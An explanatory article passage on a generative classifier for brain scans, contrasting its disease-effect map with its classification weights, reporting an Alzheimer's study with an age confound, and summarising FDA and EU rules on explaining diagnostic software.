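Here *t* is the scan, *m* is a template, *x* is 1 for patients and 0 for healthy people, *w* is a map of the disease's average effect on each voxel, and η is the variation between individuals. The model also learns a table of covariances, *C*, which describes how voxels vary together. To classify a new scan, it calculates which value of *x* is more probable. This calculation uses a weighted sum of the voxels, with weights *C*⁻¹*w*.

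These weights can differ a lot from the disease map. Suppose there are only two voxels. The disease lowers the brightness of the first, in the hippocampus, by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so *w* = (−1, 0). Each voxel's brightness varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 because some scanners produce brighter images. The classifier's weights are then about −2.8 and +2.2. It uses the second voxel to correct for the brightness of the whole image, although the disease doesn't affect that voxel.

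The disease map is easier for a doctor to understand, but the weights show what the classifier uses. The classifier only adds up weighted voxels, so the weights also give the exact effect of any edit, however large.

Mauri and colleagues tested the method on grey-matter maps from 100 people with Alzheimer's disease, whose average age was 77, and 336 healthy people, whose average age was 44. When the model included age, its accuracy was 88.1%, and the disease map highlighted the hippocampus in particular. When they left age out, the accuracy was 87.4%, a difference of about three people, but the map now strongly reflected ageing. (Calling everyone healthy would have been 77% accurate.)

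The researchers warn that an unrecorded cause of both the disease and the brain changes would distort the method's map, as age did. They did not compare the method with a neural network on Alzheimer's disease. In predicting age from brain scans, it generally did better than a convolutional network with up to about 2,600 training subjects, and worse with more. Most collections of scans for a particular disease are no larger than that.

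### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union regulate as medical devices any software that analyses scans for diagnosis. The maker has to provide evidence that the software is safe and performs well enough for its stated purpose. The FDA also encourages makers to explain how a device works, what data they used to test it and where it is likely to fail. The EU's AI Act adds a duty for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be accurate, robust, and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. The EU postponed these duties in 2026.

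Neither the FDA nor the EU generally requires an experiment showing that a classifier uses a particular feature. A maker could therefore bring a classifier to market based on its performance, without knowing whether it uses hippocampal volume. To claim that the classifier bases its result on that volume, the maker would need evidence.
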